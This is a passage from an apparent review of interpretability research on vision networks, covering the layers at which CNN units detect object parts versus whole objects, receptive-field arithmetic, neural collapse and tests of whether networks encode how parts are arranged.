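On average, part detection improves at every layer up to the last, but individual parts vary. The best unit for bicycle wheels is at conv4. The best unit for a cat's eye is at conv3, two layers before the best unit for the head that contains it, though the eye's highest score is very low. Ears are also parts of heads, but they are best detected at conv5, the same layer as the head.

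The scores at early layers partly reflect the linear model's contribution. The conv1 filters cover 11 by 11 pixels, far too few to show a cow's torso, yet the best conv1 unit scores 43.1. The torso takes up a fairly predictable place in a crop of a cow, and the linear model can learn where that is. Without the model, conv1 units score zero on torsos, and the mean for single units at conv5 falls from 19.0 to 6.1. The rise in scores from layer to layer is therefore more informative than the score at any one layer.

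Even with this help, only 34 of the 105 parts reached an AP of 30 at conv5, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues consider a generous threshold for counting as a detector. For 71 parts, some combination of units found more than half of the instances, but often with many false alarms. Relatively larger parts tended to have a higher AP (correlation 0.7), though wheels and people's heads scored well despite being fairly small.

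These results seem to conflict with the human labels from 2015, in which part units were most common around conv4 in the object network. In an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues got a mean AP of 21.5 at conv4 and 23.2 at conv5 for the best combinations. Both findings can be true, because conv5 could have fewer part units than conv4 even if its best ones respond to parts more accurately.

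A VGG-16 trained to detect objects showed a steeper rise, from 12.9 at the end of the third group to 21.5 at the end of the fourth and 26.1 at the end of the fifth. This test used only the last layer of each group, so it can't show whether there is a peak at conv5_1.

### How many units respond to parts?

PASCAL-Part lacks labels for many parts, such as a car's door handle, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked two expert annotators to judge all 256 units at conv5. For each unit and each kind of object, an annotator saw the ten images with the strongest responses and decided whether the highlighted areas covered the same thing in at least seven. The annotators agreed on 79% of the cases they both judged.

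On average, 7% of the units responded to a part of a given kind of object. Another 3% responded to background and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several adjoining parts. The rest showed no consistent pattern that the annotators could name. The annotators did not have "whole object" as an option, so the experiment can't show whether part units outnumber object units.

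The annotators recognised 59 of the dataset's parts, compared with 34 under the AP test. They also named 29 parts that the dataset lacks, including a bicycle's spokes and a car's grill. The human test is easier to pass because it uses only a unit's strongest responses. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers, who had looked at a few striking images, thought part detectors were more common.

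Although part units are few, the network relies on them heavily. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set one unit's activation map to zero at a time and recorded how much the score for the correct object fell. About nine of the 256 units clearly mattered for each kind of object, and 40% of those nine were part units. Removing all nine lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while removing the other 247 lowered it by 28.8. An explanation of "car" that mentions wheels at conv5 can therefore describe something the network uses, even though most units there have no part label.

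### Parts spread over several units

A layer may also represent a part that none of its units detects well. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) looked for parts in the combined responses of all the units at one position. They studied six kinds of vehicle, using a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

At the end of the fourth group, each position in the grid has 512 responses, one per unit. Wang and colleagues collected many such lists of responses from photographs of cars, scaled each list to the same magnitude and grouped similar lists into clusters. After merging some clusters, they had 176. To use a cluster as a detector, they measured how close the responses at a new position were to the cluster's centre. A detection counted as correct if it fell within 56 pixels of a labelled point, which is a lenient rule for images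 whose shorter side is 224 pixels.

For seven labelled features of cars, the best clusters had a mean average precision of 45, compared with 38 for the best single units. The gap was wider on a denser set of 35 car parts, at 53 against 36. There were only 176 clusters and 512 units, so the clusters' higher scores didn't come from having more candidates to choose from. However, the clusters had the advantage of being drawn only from car photographs, while the units are shared across all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Linear classifiers trained on labelled examples scored higher than both, with a mean of 58 on the seven features, so the layer holds more information about parts than the clusters capture.

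Wang and colleagues also compared clusters from different depths.

| Feature of the car | End of group 4 | End of group 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 92 | 83 |
| Windscreen | 51 | 61 |
| Rear window | 27 | 27 |
| Headlight | 41 | 55 |
| Rear light | 36 | 29 |
| Front | 46 | 45 |
| Side | 18 | 29 |
| Mean | 45 | 47 |

Clusters from the end of the third group did worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to receptive fields too small to cover a whole part. They conclude that the fourth group suits small parts like wheels and the fifth suits big ones like windscreens. The wheel, windscreen, rear light and side fit this conclusion, but the headlight is smaller than a wheel and does clearly better in the fifth group. The comparison covers only seven features of one kind of object, so size is a plausible but unestablished explanation of the differences.

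Many clusters matched two to four parts that look alike, such as a car's side window and front window, rather than a single named part. A layer may therefore represent a visual pattern that several parts share, and a label like "side window" may be narrower than that pattern.

### Training on scenes, on objects or without labels

The training data mostly affect the deeper layers. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 photographs, half of objects and half of scenes, through their two AlexNets, one trained on objects and the other on scenes. They then picked the 100 photographs that activated each layer most. After conv2, object photographs made up 55% of the top 100 in the object network and 47% in the scene network. In the layer just before the output, the shares were 78% and 24%.

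Networks trained on scenes detect object parts less well than networks trained on ImageNet. For the best combinations of units at conv5, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured a mean AP of 18.1 in an AlexNet trained on scenes and 23.2 in one trained on ImageNet. The scene network's score barely changed with depth; it was 17.5 at conv3. However, Bau and colleagues found that scene training produces more detectors overall at the last convolutional layer.

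A likely reason is that objects are the parts of a scene. In the 2015 study, Zhou and colleagues removed outlined objects from photographs one at a time for as long as the network still classified the scene correctly. In 87% of the bedrooms, the bed was among the objects that remained. The number of units that detected an object also correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it occurred (0.54).

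This affects how to interpret the VGG-16 result, which comes from a network trained to classify scenes. Its object detectors are intermediate steps towards an answer like "street", and they peak in the last convolutional layer. In a network trained on ImageNet, the "car" output is itself trained to detect whole cars, so wheel units at conv5 necessarily come before a whole-object detector. But other whole-object units can appear in the same layer as part units. In the 2015 object network, 15 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer responded to dogs, and several others responded to parts of dogs.

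Retraining a network can change which concepts the units in a layer detect. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes, 139 of the 256 units at conv5 kept their concept. Two dog units became horse and cow units, and a unit for white dogs became one for waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed, 47 kept responding to a similar shape, but only 13 switched to a similar type of object.

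Networks can also learn without human labels, by solving tasks whose answers are already in the data, such as adding colour to grey photographs, reassembling shuffled pieces of an image or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of twelve such networks, nearly all versions of AlexNet, the last convolutional layer had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. Layers at the same depth can therefore detect mostly textures or many objects, depending on how the network was trained.

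The training task also affects which detectors a network develops. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, since its input has no colour. The networks trained to predict sounds or reorder shuffled pieces developed some part and object detectors, perhaps because recognising people and cars helps with the first task and recognising parts helps with the second. An 18-layer ResNet trained to write captions developed many object detectors, although it was given no outlines or list of object categories.

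Contrastive learning trains a network without labels by teaching it to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) identifies units that respond more to faces than to other categories in each of six layers, starting with the first. Silencing these units in the first five layers strongly reduced the sixth layer's response to faces relative to the other categories. The early units may not represent whole faces, because the test compares responses to categories of images and doesn't check which region a unit covers. A unit that responds to a curve common in faces could pass.

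## Why would parts appear at shallower layers than whole objects?

The evidence that parts appear at shallower layers than whole objects is weak, but there are plausible reasons to expect that order. Units in shallow layers may respond to regions too small to contain a whole object. The training target may make parts useful in the layers before the output and whole objects useful only at the output. The network may also lose the differences between an object's parts as it separates the classes, which would leave fewer distinct parts in the deepest layers.

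### Receptive-field size

In a convolutional network, the size of a receptive field follows from the design. Each layer l has a filter width k and a stride s, which is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Let r be the width of the receptive field in pixels, and let j be the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's map. Both equal 1 for the image itself, and each layer updates them:

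r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) × j_(l−1)

j_l = j_(l−1) × s_l

A filter of width k combines k neighbouring positions of the previous layer. One position contributes a field of width r, and each of the other k − 1 extends it by j pixels. Summing these extensions over all layers gives the formula that *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives, r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) × (the product of all earlier strides).

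AlexNet has pooling layers (pool1 and pool2) between some of its convolutional layers. They shrink the map by keeping the largest value in each small window, and they enter the calculation like any other layer.

| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Receptive field (pixels) | Distance between positions (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 | 4 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 | 8 |
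| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 | 8 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 | 16 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 67 + 2 × 16 = 99 | 16 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 99 + 2 × 16 = 131 | 16 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 131 + 2 × 16 = 163 | 16 |

Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, list the same sizes for the five convolutional layers.

In an image of a car 150 pixels wide with wheels 40 pixels wide, a wheel is too big for a conv1 receptive field but fits in a conv2 receptive field. The car doesn't fit until conv5. If a unit had to cover a whole part or object to detect it, wheel detectors could appear from conv2 onwards and car detectors only at conv5.

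The exact sizes depend on design details. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists 47, 87, 119 and 151 pixels for conv2 to conv5 of a similar network, which match the recursion if the pooling windows are 2 positions wide instead of 3. For VGG-16, it lists 132 pixels at conv5_1, 164 at conv5_2 and 196 at conv5_3. The 150-pixel car therefore first fits at conv5_2, between the layer where Bau, Zhu and colleagues found the most part classes and the layer where they found the most object classes. This agreement with the explanation depends on the car's size, because a car 120 pixels wide would already fit at conv5_1.

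Whether a part or a whole object fits in a layer's receptive field depends on its size in pixels. A distant car 40 pixels wide fits in a conv2 field, while a wheel in a close-up may need conv5. Parts would appear at shallower layers only because a part is always smaller than its own whole in the same photograph. Even then, size doesn't reliably predict depth. In Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' tests, the best units for a cat's ear and for its much larger head were both at conv5.

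A unit can also match the label "car" when its receptive field is smaller than a car. For example, a unit that responds to any piece of car bodywork can activate at many positions, so its activation map can cover much of the car even though each response depends only on the part inside the receptive field.

### The region that affects a unit in practice

The computed size of the receptive field is an upper limit, because most pixels near its edge barely affect the unit. In one dimension, two layers with filters 3 positions wide give a field 5 pixels wide, whose pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to the unit. After ten such layers, the field is 21 pixels wide, and the centre pixel has 8,953 paths to the unit while each edge pixel still has one.

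*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a unit's effective receptive field as the region with a non-negligible influence on its response. The paper measures influence by how much the response changes when a pixel changes slightly. For n layers with equal weights, filters k pixels wide and a stride of 1, the influence approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12). With filters 3 pixels wide, 20 layers have a computed field 41 pixels wide, but about 95% of the influence falls within the central 15 pixels. With 80 layers, the computed field grows to 161 pixels and the effective one only to about 29.

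The derivation assumes a simplified network, but Luo and colleagues found nearly the same growth in networks with random weights and the usual step of setting negative values to zero. Larger strides widened the effective field considerably. Training also widened it, from a diameter of about 100 pixels to almost 150 in a ResNet that they trained to outline objects in street scenes. The computed field in that network was 505 pixels wide.

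Zhou and colleagues (2015) measured receptive fields directly in the two trained AlexNets. For each unit, they took the images with the strongest responses and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering one 11-by-11-pixel patch per copy and shifting the patch by 3 pixels each time. A patch belonged to the unit's actual receptive field if covering it changed the response a lot. The researchers then centred the resulting maps on the position of the strongest response and averaged them.

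| Layer | Computed width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 (after conv5) | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

By these measurements, the 40-pixel wheel fits within the average receptive field at conv3, but the 150-pixel car is more than twice as wide as the average field even after conv5. From conv3 to pool5, the computed field doubles while the measured one grows by only 38%, so receptive field growth can explain less of any shift from parts to objects than the computed sizes suggest.

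The measured sizes may be somewhat too small. If a unit responds to either of two wheels, covering one may barely change its response, so the method would miss both. Still, a unit labelled "car" probably responds either to cars that are small in the image or to part of a larger one.

Long and colleagues also found that deep features stay local. They replaced each small patch of a photograph with an average of the patches whose features were most similar. This put other eyes and noses in the right places on a cat, even though the receptive fields at these layers covered much of the animal.

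They then tested how well a linear classifier could use each layer's features to identify a marked point on an object, such as a cat's left eye. Its mean accuracy was 20% at conv1, 47% at conv2, 54% at conv3, 56% at conv4 and 54% at conv5. For comparison, they also tested SIFT, a hand-designed description of the area around a point. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% as the radius of that area grew from 10 to 40 pixels, then fell to 44% at 160 pixels. Since widening the area eventually lowered SIFT's accuracy, the deeper layers probably identify parts better because they compute more complex features, and not only because their receptive fields are wider.

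Stronger evidence that reach matters comes from experiments on image size. *Size Matters* (2021) and *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) measure how well a simple classifier can separate the classes using each layer's activations. In VGG-type networks, separation stops improving at the first layer whose input already has a receptive field larger than the image. On images 32 pixels wide, that would make the last six of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers useless. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) calls the rule an oversimplification, but reports that removing such layers did not reduce accuracy. Deeper layers in these networks thus seem to need a growing receptive field to contribute anything. But the experiments measured how well whole-image classes separate, so they don't show whether parts become detectable before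 wholes.

### The training target

Car detectors are an intermediate step for a network that classifies scenes such as "street", whereas a network that classifies objects may need only wheel and door detectors until it outputs "car". On this explanation, what a network represents in its deep layers depends on which features are useful immediately before the output.

Objects are fairly clearly useful intermediate concepts for recognizing scenes. When Zhou and colleagues stripped photographs down to the objects that the scene network needed to classify them, a bookcase remained in 96% of the bookstores, paintings in 81% of the art galleries and a carousel in 75% of the amusement parks.

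They argue that the useful parts of objects are much less clear. The things in a bedroom can be arranged in many ways, but a car's parts have a fixed layout, so many ways of dividing up the car would work equally well for recognition. A network could rely on the patch where a wheel arch meets a door, which has no name and would never be labeled as a part. This may be one reason so few units in object networks match named parts.

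The two AlexNets have the same design and nearly the same measured receptive fields (72.0 and 70.3 pixels at pool5), so receptive-field size can't by itself explain why the scene network has more object units and the object network more part units. The networks differ in their training target, which is the more obvious explanation, and also in their training photographs. Photographs of scenes probably show many objects at a small size, so more whole objects would fit into a 72-pixel field. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could train two networks on the same street photographs, one to name the kind of street and the other to name the most prominent vehicle.

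The training target explains which concepts are worth learning better than it explains their depth. Labeling an image "car" doesn't require wheels to appear at conv4 rather than conv2. Whole objects can also appear before the output when the target is an object label, as the object network's last convolutional layer had dog units. A general dog unit could help narrow down ImageNet's many animal categories before the output picks one.

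### Class separation near the output

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies almost all of its training images correctly. They looked at the last-layer features, the list of numbers from which the network computes its class scores. As training went on, four things happened together, which they call neural collapse:

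1. The features of all training images in a class converged to the class average.
2. The class averages moved towards equal distances from their common centre and equal, maximally wide angles to each other.
3. The weights that the output uses for each class lined up with that class's average.
4. The network's decision came to match a simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest average.

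The convergence within classes could merge parts. If a photograph of a car's front and one of its rear end up with the same features, those features can't be used to tell whether headlights or rear lights are visible. An analysis of this layer would find the concept "car" but not the car's parts.

Papyan and colleagues measure this convergence as Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C, where Σ_W describes how features vary within classes, Σ_B describes how the class averages vary, C is the number of classes, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse that works like division. Suppose there are two classes and one feature, which averages 10 for cars and 0 for vans. The variance between classes is then 25. If the variance within each class is 1, the measure is (1/25)/2, or 0.02. It reaches zero when all cars share one value and all vans share another.

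They trained 480 networks, covering three kinds of convolutional network and seven datasets, and the measure fell during training throughout, though by widely varying amounts. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in these results it is about 0.0001 for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) but stays above 1 for ImageNet. So differences within a class largely remain on ImageNet, the dataset most relevant to wheels and cars. Collapse also occurs mainly in the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that it does not carry over to test images for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

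Even complete collapse wouldn't necessarily merge the parts within an activation map. ResNet-50 averages each map over positions before computing its class scores. If two of its units give (4, 0) at a wheel and (0, 4) at a door, their average over both positions is (2, 2). Every car could have this average while wheels and doors remained easy to tell apart in the maps. In AlexNet, two more layers lie between conv5 and the class scores, so the detector counts at conv5 come from an earlier layer than the features Papyan and colleagues studied.

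Evidence on intermediate layers is thinner. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, used five sets of small images to track three networks layer by layer: a six-layer fully connected network, an 11-layer VGG and an 18-layer ResNet. Variation within classes usually fell steadily across the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class averages kept widening up to the last layer. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, training didn't clearly reduce variation within classes.

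This pattern fits poorly with the idea that parts merge near the output. If parts merged because variation within classes falls, most of the merging would happen in the shallower layers. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) also reports that the deepest features usually vary less than intermediate ones but don't collapse exactly.

The features of a class can also keep their structure as their spread shrinks. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) repeats the six-layer experiment and adds a measure of within-class variability based on topology, the mathematics of shape. As in the original experiment, the usual measure fell with depth and with further training. The topological measure rose late in training, most strongly in the deepest layers. On CIFAR-100, it ended at 5.3 times its initial value in the last hidden layer. The features of different cars could therefore move closer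 together and still differ in an organised way.

None of these experiments compares the features of a wheel with those of a door. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for finding concepts, uses the merging argument as a reason to look at earlier layers, but describes progressive merging as "commonly assumed". Merging remains a reasonable hypothesis about parts, though the evidence is better for whole-image features. It could explain only why parts are lost in deep layers, not why they would first appear at a shallower layer than wholes.

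### What would tell the explanations apart?

These explanations differ most clearly in a network whose first layer already covers the whole image, such as a vision transformer or Parker and colleagues' plain six-layer network.

| Explanation | Prediction if the first layer covers the whole image | Change that should affect the order |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive-field size | Nothing forces wheels to appear before cars | In a convolutional network, change how large wheels and cars are in the photographs |
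| Training target | Wheels are common just before an output that names cars, and cars just before one that names streets | Keep the photographs and change the labels |
| Class separation | Wheels and doors become harder to tell apart in the deep layers | Train for longer, or train without class labels |

If parts still appeared before whole objects in such a network, a limited receptive field couldn't be the only cause, but that wouldn't show that the training target was responsible. Detecting a car may take more steps of computation than detecting a wheel, whatever the receptive field and training target. The network might also learn to use nearby pixels first even though it has access to all of them, much as convolutional units use only the middle of their receptive fields.

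Class separation doesn't seem to depend on limited reach. Parker and colleagues found it in their plain network, and *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports it in a small vision transformer trained on handwritten digits. In that transformer, the measure of variation within classes settled between 0.015 and 0.021. So if merging affects parts, it should affect them in transformers too, at least those trained to separate classes.

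Researchers could test whether receptive-field size or the training target determines the order by training a convolutional network on photographs that reverse the usual sizes, with distant cars 40 pixels wide and close-ups of wheels 150 pixels wide. If size determines the order, car detectors should appear at shallower layers than wheel detectors. If the training target determines it, reversing the sizes should make little difference as long as the labels stay the same. The network would have to be trained on these photographs because filters learned from large cars may not respond to small ones.

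Merging needs a different test, which compares features at individual positions. If merging happens, the features at a car's wheel and at its door should become more alike with depth, and classifiers trained on each layer separately should distinguish them less accurately at deeper layers.

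## Does a unit that responds to a whole object represent the whole or a collection of parts?

Network Dissection labels a unit "car" when the regions where it responds strongly overlap enough with the regions outlined as cars. A unit could get this label by adding up evidence from wheels, windows and doors wherever they appear, or by responding only when those parts are arranged as a car. Car parts in ordinary photographs are nearly always arranged that way, so both kinds of unit would respond strongly in much the same regions. Telling them apart requires images that contain the right parts in the wrong places.

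### Adding up parts or checking their arrangement

Let x_i be 1 if part i is somewhere in the unit's receptive field and 0 if it isn't, and let w_i be the weight of that part. An additive unit computes

response = Σ w_i x_i.

A configural unit also depends on how the parts are arranged. One simple version is

response = g × Σ w_i x_i,

where g runs from 0 (no part is in the right place relative to another) to 1 (all of them are).

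Suppose a car has four parts: two wheels with a weight of 3 each, and a door and a window with a weight of 2 each. The parts form six pairs, and g can be the share of pairs that are present and correctly arranged. The window should be above the door and both wheels, the door should be above both wheels, and the wheels should be side by side. If the car is scrambled so that the wheels are at the top, the door is below them and the window is at the bottom, only the two wheels are still correctly arranged relative to each other, so g falls to 1/6.

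| Image | Additive unit | Configural unit |
|---|---|---|
| Intact car | 10 | 10 |
| Scrambled car | 10 | 1.7 |
| Car without its window | 8 | 4 |
| Car without its door | 8 | 4 |
| Car without either | 6 | 1 |

Scrambling leaves the additive unit's response unchanged and nearly eliminates the configural unit's. The last three rows give a second test, which removes parts instead of scrambling them. Removing either the window or the door alone lowers the additive unit's response by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4. For the configural unit, removing either one alone lowers the response by 6, but removing both lowers it by 9 instead of 12, because the parts interact.

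A convolutional network could learn units that represent whole objects or units that represent collections of parts. Its filters have a separate weight for each position, so a deep filter can favour wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. Most experiments on whether training produces such filters test a network's final answer instead of a single hidden unit.

### Classifying without any arrangement

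Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that can only add. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which they replaced many of the filters 3 positions wide with filters 1 position wide. This limits the receptive field in the last convolutional layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The network computes 2,048 features for each patch of that size, turns them into a score for every category, and averages the scores over all N patches:

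score for category c = (1/N) Σ_p w_c · f(patch p).

The arrangement of features inside a patch still matters, but rearranging whole patches would not change the average. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

Using patches 17 pixels wide, BagNet had the correct ImageNet category among its five best guesses for 80.5% of images, about as often as AlexNet. Patches 33 pixels wide, about the width of one wheel on a car 160 pixels wide, raised this to 87.6%. Most of the evidence came from the objects themselves, such as a flamingo's beak, but some came from things that tend to appear with them. BagNet recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

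High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore no evidence that a network uses the arrangement of distant parts. Ordinary networks may still use it, and Brendel and Bethge ran two tests of whether they do. In the first, they gave VGG-16 images that an algorithm had turned into textures, which roughly preserves the local features but not their positions. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while the images became much harder for people to recognize. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets, so this result covers only one family of networks.

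In the second test, shown in the last rows of the table above, Brendel and Bethge blanked out patches one at a time, then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. VGG-16 showed few interactions between regions more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more of these interactions, so the additive formula describes them less well.

### Silhouettes with the wrong half

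A silhouette has no texture, so a network can recognise it only by its shape. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) concluded that convolutional networks encode local pieces of a contour but not how the pieces fit together. Baker and Elder (2022) tested this with animal silhouettes in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. As Samet (2025) describes in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, they cut each animal in two horizontally, turned one half around and rejoined the halves. This preserves most of the outline's local curves, but a bear's legs, for instance, point the wrong way.

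People recognised significantly fewer of the altered animals, but the convolutional networks were insensitive to the change (AZoLifeSciences, *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration*, 2022). Changes to training and architecture that should have made the networks more brain-like did not help. Elder speculates that networks would need to learn a wider range of tasks than naming categories.

The manipulation has weaknesses. Turning around half of a symmetrical shape leaves the shape unchanged, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement. A network may also give the same answer for both versions because the half that stayed in place contains enough evidence for that answer.

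### Convolutional networks can learn arrangement

Cutting up an image creates artificial edges and damages the parts as well as their arrangement. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided this by scrambling features inside the network. They trained a base network with a small receptive field, froze it, and trained a second network on its output that could combine features from the whole image. If the arrangement of features carries useful information, the second network should improve accuracy, but by less when their positions are scrambled.

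On 75,471 line drawings in 125 categories, the second network raised accuracy a lot when the receptive fields were smallest (11 and 23 pixels wide), and scrambling during training removed part of that gain. On animal photographs and ImageNet, the gain was small and vanished with scrambling. Scrambling a trained network's features at test time similarly had a very strong effect on drawings and a fairly weak one on animal photographs.

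The same network architecture can thus be nearly additive or clearly configural, depending on its training data. Drawings have no texture, so there is little to learn from them besides the arrangement of lines. Even within ImageNet, Farahat and colleagues found that scrambling hurt recognition of some categories much more than others. They also found that the networks learned arrangement only up to an intermediate scale, short of the whole object.

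Arrangement also matters for faces. Every face has the same parts, so encoding the distances between those parts can help a network tell people apart. Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, edited photographs and ran them through two convolutional networks trained to identify people. Changing the distance between the eyes, or between nose and mouth, altered the networks' representations more than replacing the eyes or mouth with someone else's.

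### The same pieces, two animals

The most demanding test so far is in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025). It uses visual anagrams, which are pairs of images made of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. An image generator produces both at once. It starts from noise and, at every step, combines a correction that makes the picture look more like a wolf with one that makes the rearranged picture look more like an elephant.

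The test has 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

Configural Shape Score (CSS) = pairs with both answers right / all pairs.

Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A model that only added up evidence from the 16 pieces would do even worse, because it would give both images the same answer and always get one wrong.

| Model | Design | Training | Pairs right (of 72) | CSS |
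|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Convolutional | Category labels | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | Category labels | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Category labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer | Images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Images with texts | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP-G/14 | Transformer | Images with texts | 56 | 77.8% |

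BagNet's low score suggests that patterns at the seams between pieces did not distinguish the animals, since its patches can span the seams and it could have used such patterns.

Of the 86 trained models that Doshi and colleagues tested, the best were transformers that had learned without labels or from images paired with text, and they came close to human scores. A transformer design alone isn't enough for a high score. The supervised ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%), but SigLIP gets more than three times as many pairs right. Training a network to prefer shape over texture raised that preference considerably but left the CSS almost unchanged.

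How a transformer encodes position also seems to matter. Supervised versions of ViT-B/16 that encode the positions of patches relative to each other scored between 38.9% and 52.8%, while the standard version, which uses a fixed code for each position, scored 23.6%.

Doshi and colleagues credit training that ties small regions to the whole image. DINOv2, for example, is trained to match its output for a small crop to another network's output for a larger crop. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in their training images, so we can't determine the cause from the ranking alone.

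A model could fail simply because the pictures look like black paint on grey and resemble few training photographs. Doshi and colleagues reply that even models with a poor CSS classify single anagram images correctly, but fail when they have to classify both images in a pair. The small number of pairs isn't a problem, since scores on a later set of 1,440 pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with the original scores.

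Supervised convolutional networks do badly on this test, but ResNet-50's 12 pairs are far more than the one expected from guessing, so its answers can't come from a pure sum over the pieces. The test covers only the arrangement of a whole animal, so it doesn't show whether a model represents the legs as parts of the animal.

### Where sensitivity to arrangement arises

In a transformer, patches can only exchange information through attention, so researchers can restrict attention at one layer and measure the effect. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, whose patches are 14 pixels wide. When they let each patch draw only on neighbours within one or two patches, the CSS dropped sharply if the restricted layer was in the middle of the network, and much less if it was near the beginning or end. When they let patches draw only on more distant ones, the CSS barely changed. The supervised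 ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches, as its lower CSS would suggest.

A second experiment also works for convolutional networks. It compares how similar a layer's activations are for three kinds of image pairs, with 60 pairs of each kind: a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces, a wolf and an elephant made of different pieces, and two wolves made of different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP-G/14, the pairs with shared pieces had the most similar activations. Just past the middle, the two wolves began to be more similar than a wolf and an elephant made of different pieces. By the last layers, the two wolves were the most similar, and sharing pieces no longer made any difference. In ResNet-50, the pairs with shared pieces were the most similar at every layer, and category had only a slight effect at the end.

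This is some evidence that the local appearance of parts fades in the deepest layers of certain networks, as the merging hypothesis predicts. But the measure compares whole images, so a layer could still keep information about the parts in a few features that barely affect overall similarity.

*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up conference poster, again places the critical stage in the middle layers. In the high-scoring models, information about each patch's position stays intact into deeper layers, while information about its content comes to include context from distant patches. Nobody has yet located a comparable stage in convolutional networks, and ResNet-50 may not have one.

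### Is "object detector" a fair name?

A unit that reliably marks cars is a car detector however it does so, just as a smoke alarm is a fire detector even though it responds to smoke. Network Dissection claims only that a unit's mask overlaps with a label. A unit that adds up evidence from separate parts is also rarely wrong in ordinary photographs, because wheels, doors and windows seldom occur together without a car.

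A unit's name can mislead when someone uses it to predict how the unit will respond to other images. A unit that represents whole cars should respond weakly to a dismantled car, whereas a unit that adds up its parts should respond about as strongly as it does to an intact one. In the report by AZoLifeSciences, Elder gives the example of a traffic-safety system that perceives only fragments and so misjudges the danger to vulnerable road users. Similarly, if a concept-based explanation shows "car" as a single concept at a deep layer, the reader may conclude that the network represents the whole object, when the unit may only be adding up wheels and doors.

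"Car detector" is therefore a fair name for what a unit marks, but it overstates what the unit encodes unless someone has also tested whether the response depends on how the car's parts are arranged. A simple test would be to take photographs in which the unit's mask covers the car, move the car's parts around, and measure how much of the response remains. None of the experiments above did this for units that Network Dissection had labelled. The anagram results suggest that much of the response would remain in a supervised network like ResNet-50. A sharp drop would be more likely in DINOv2 or SigLIP, at least from the middle layers onwards.

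## Do vision transformers show the same order?

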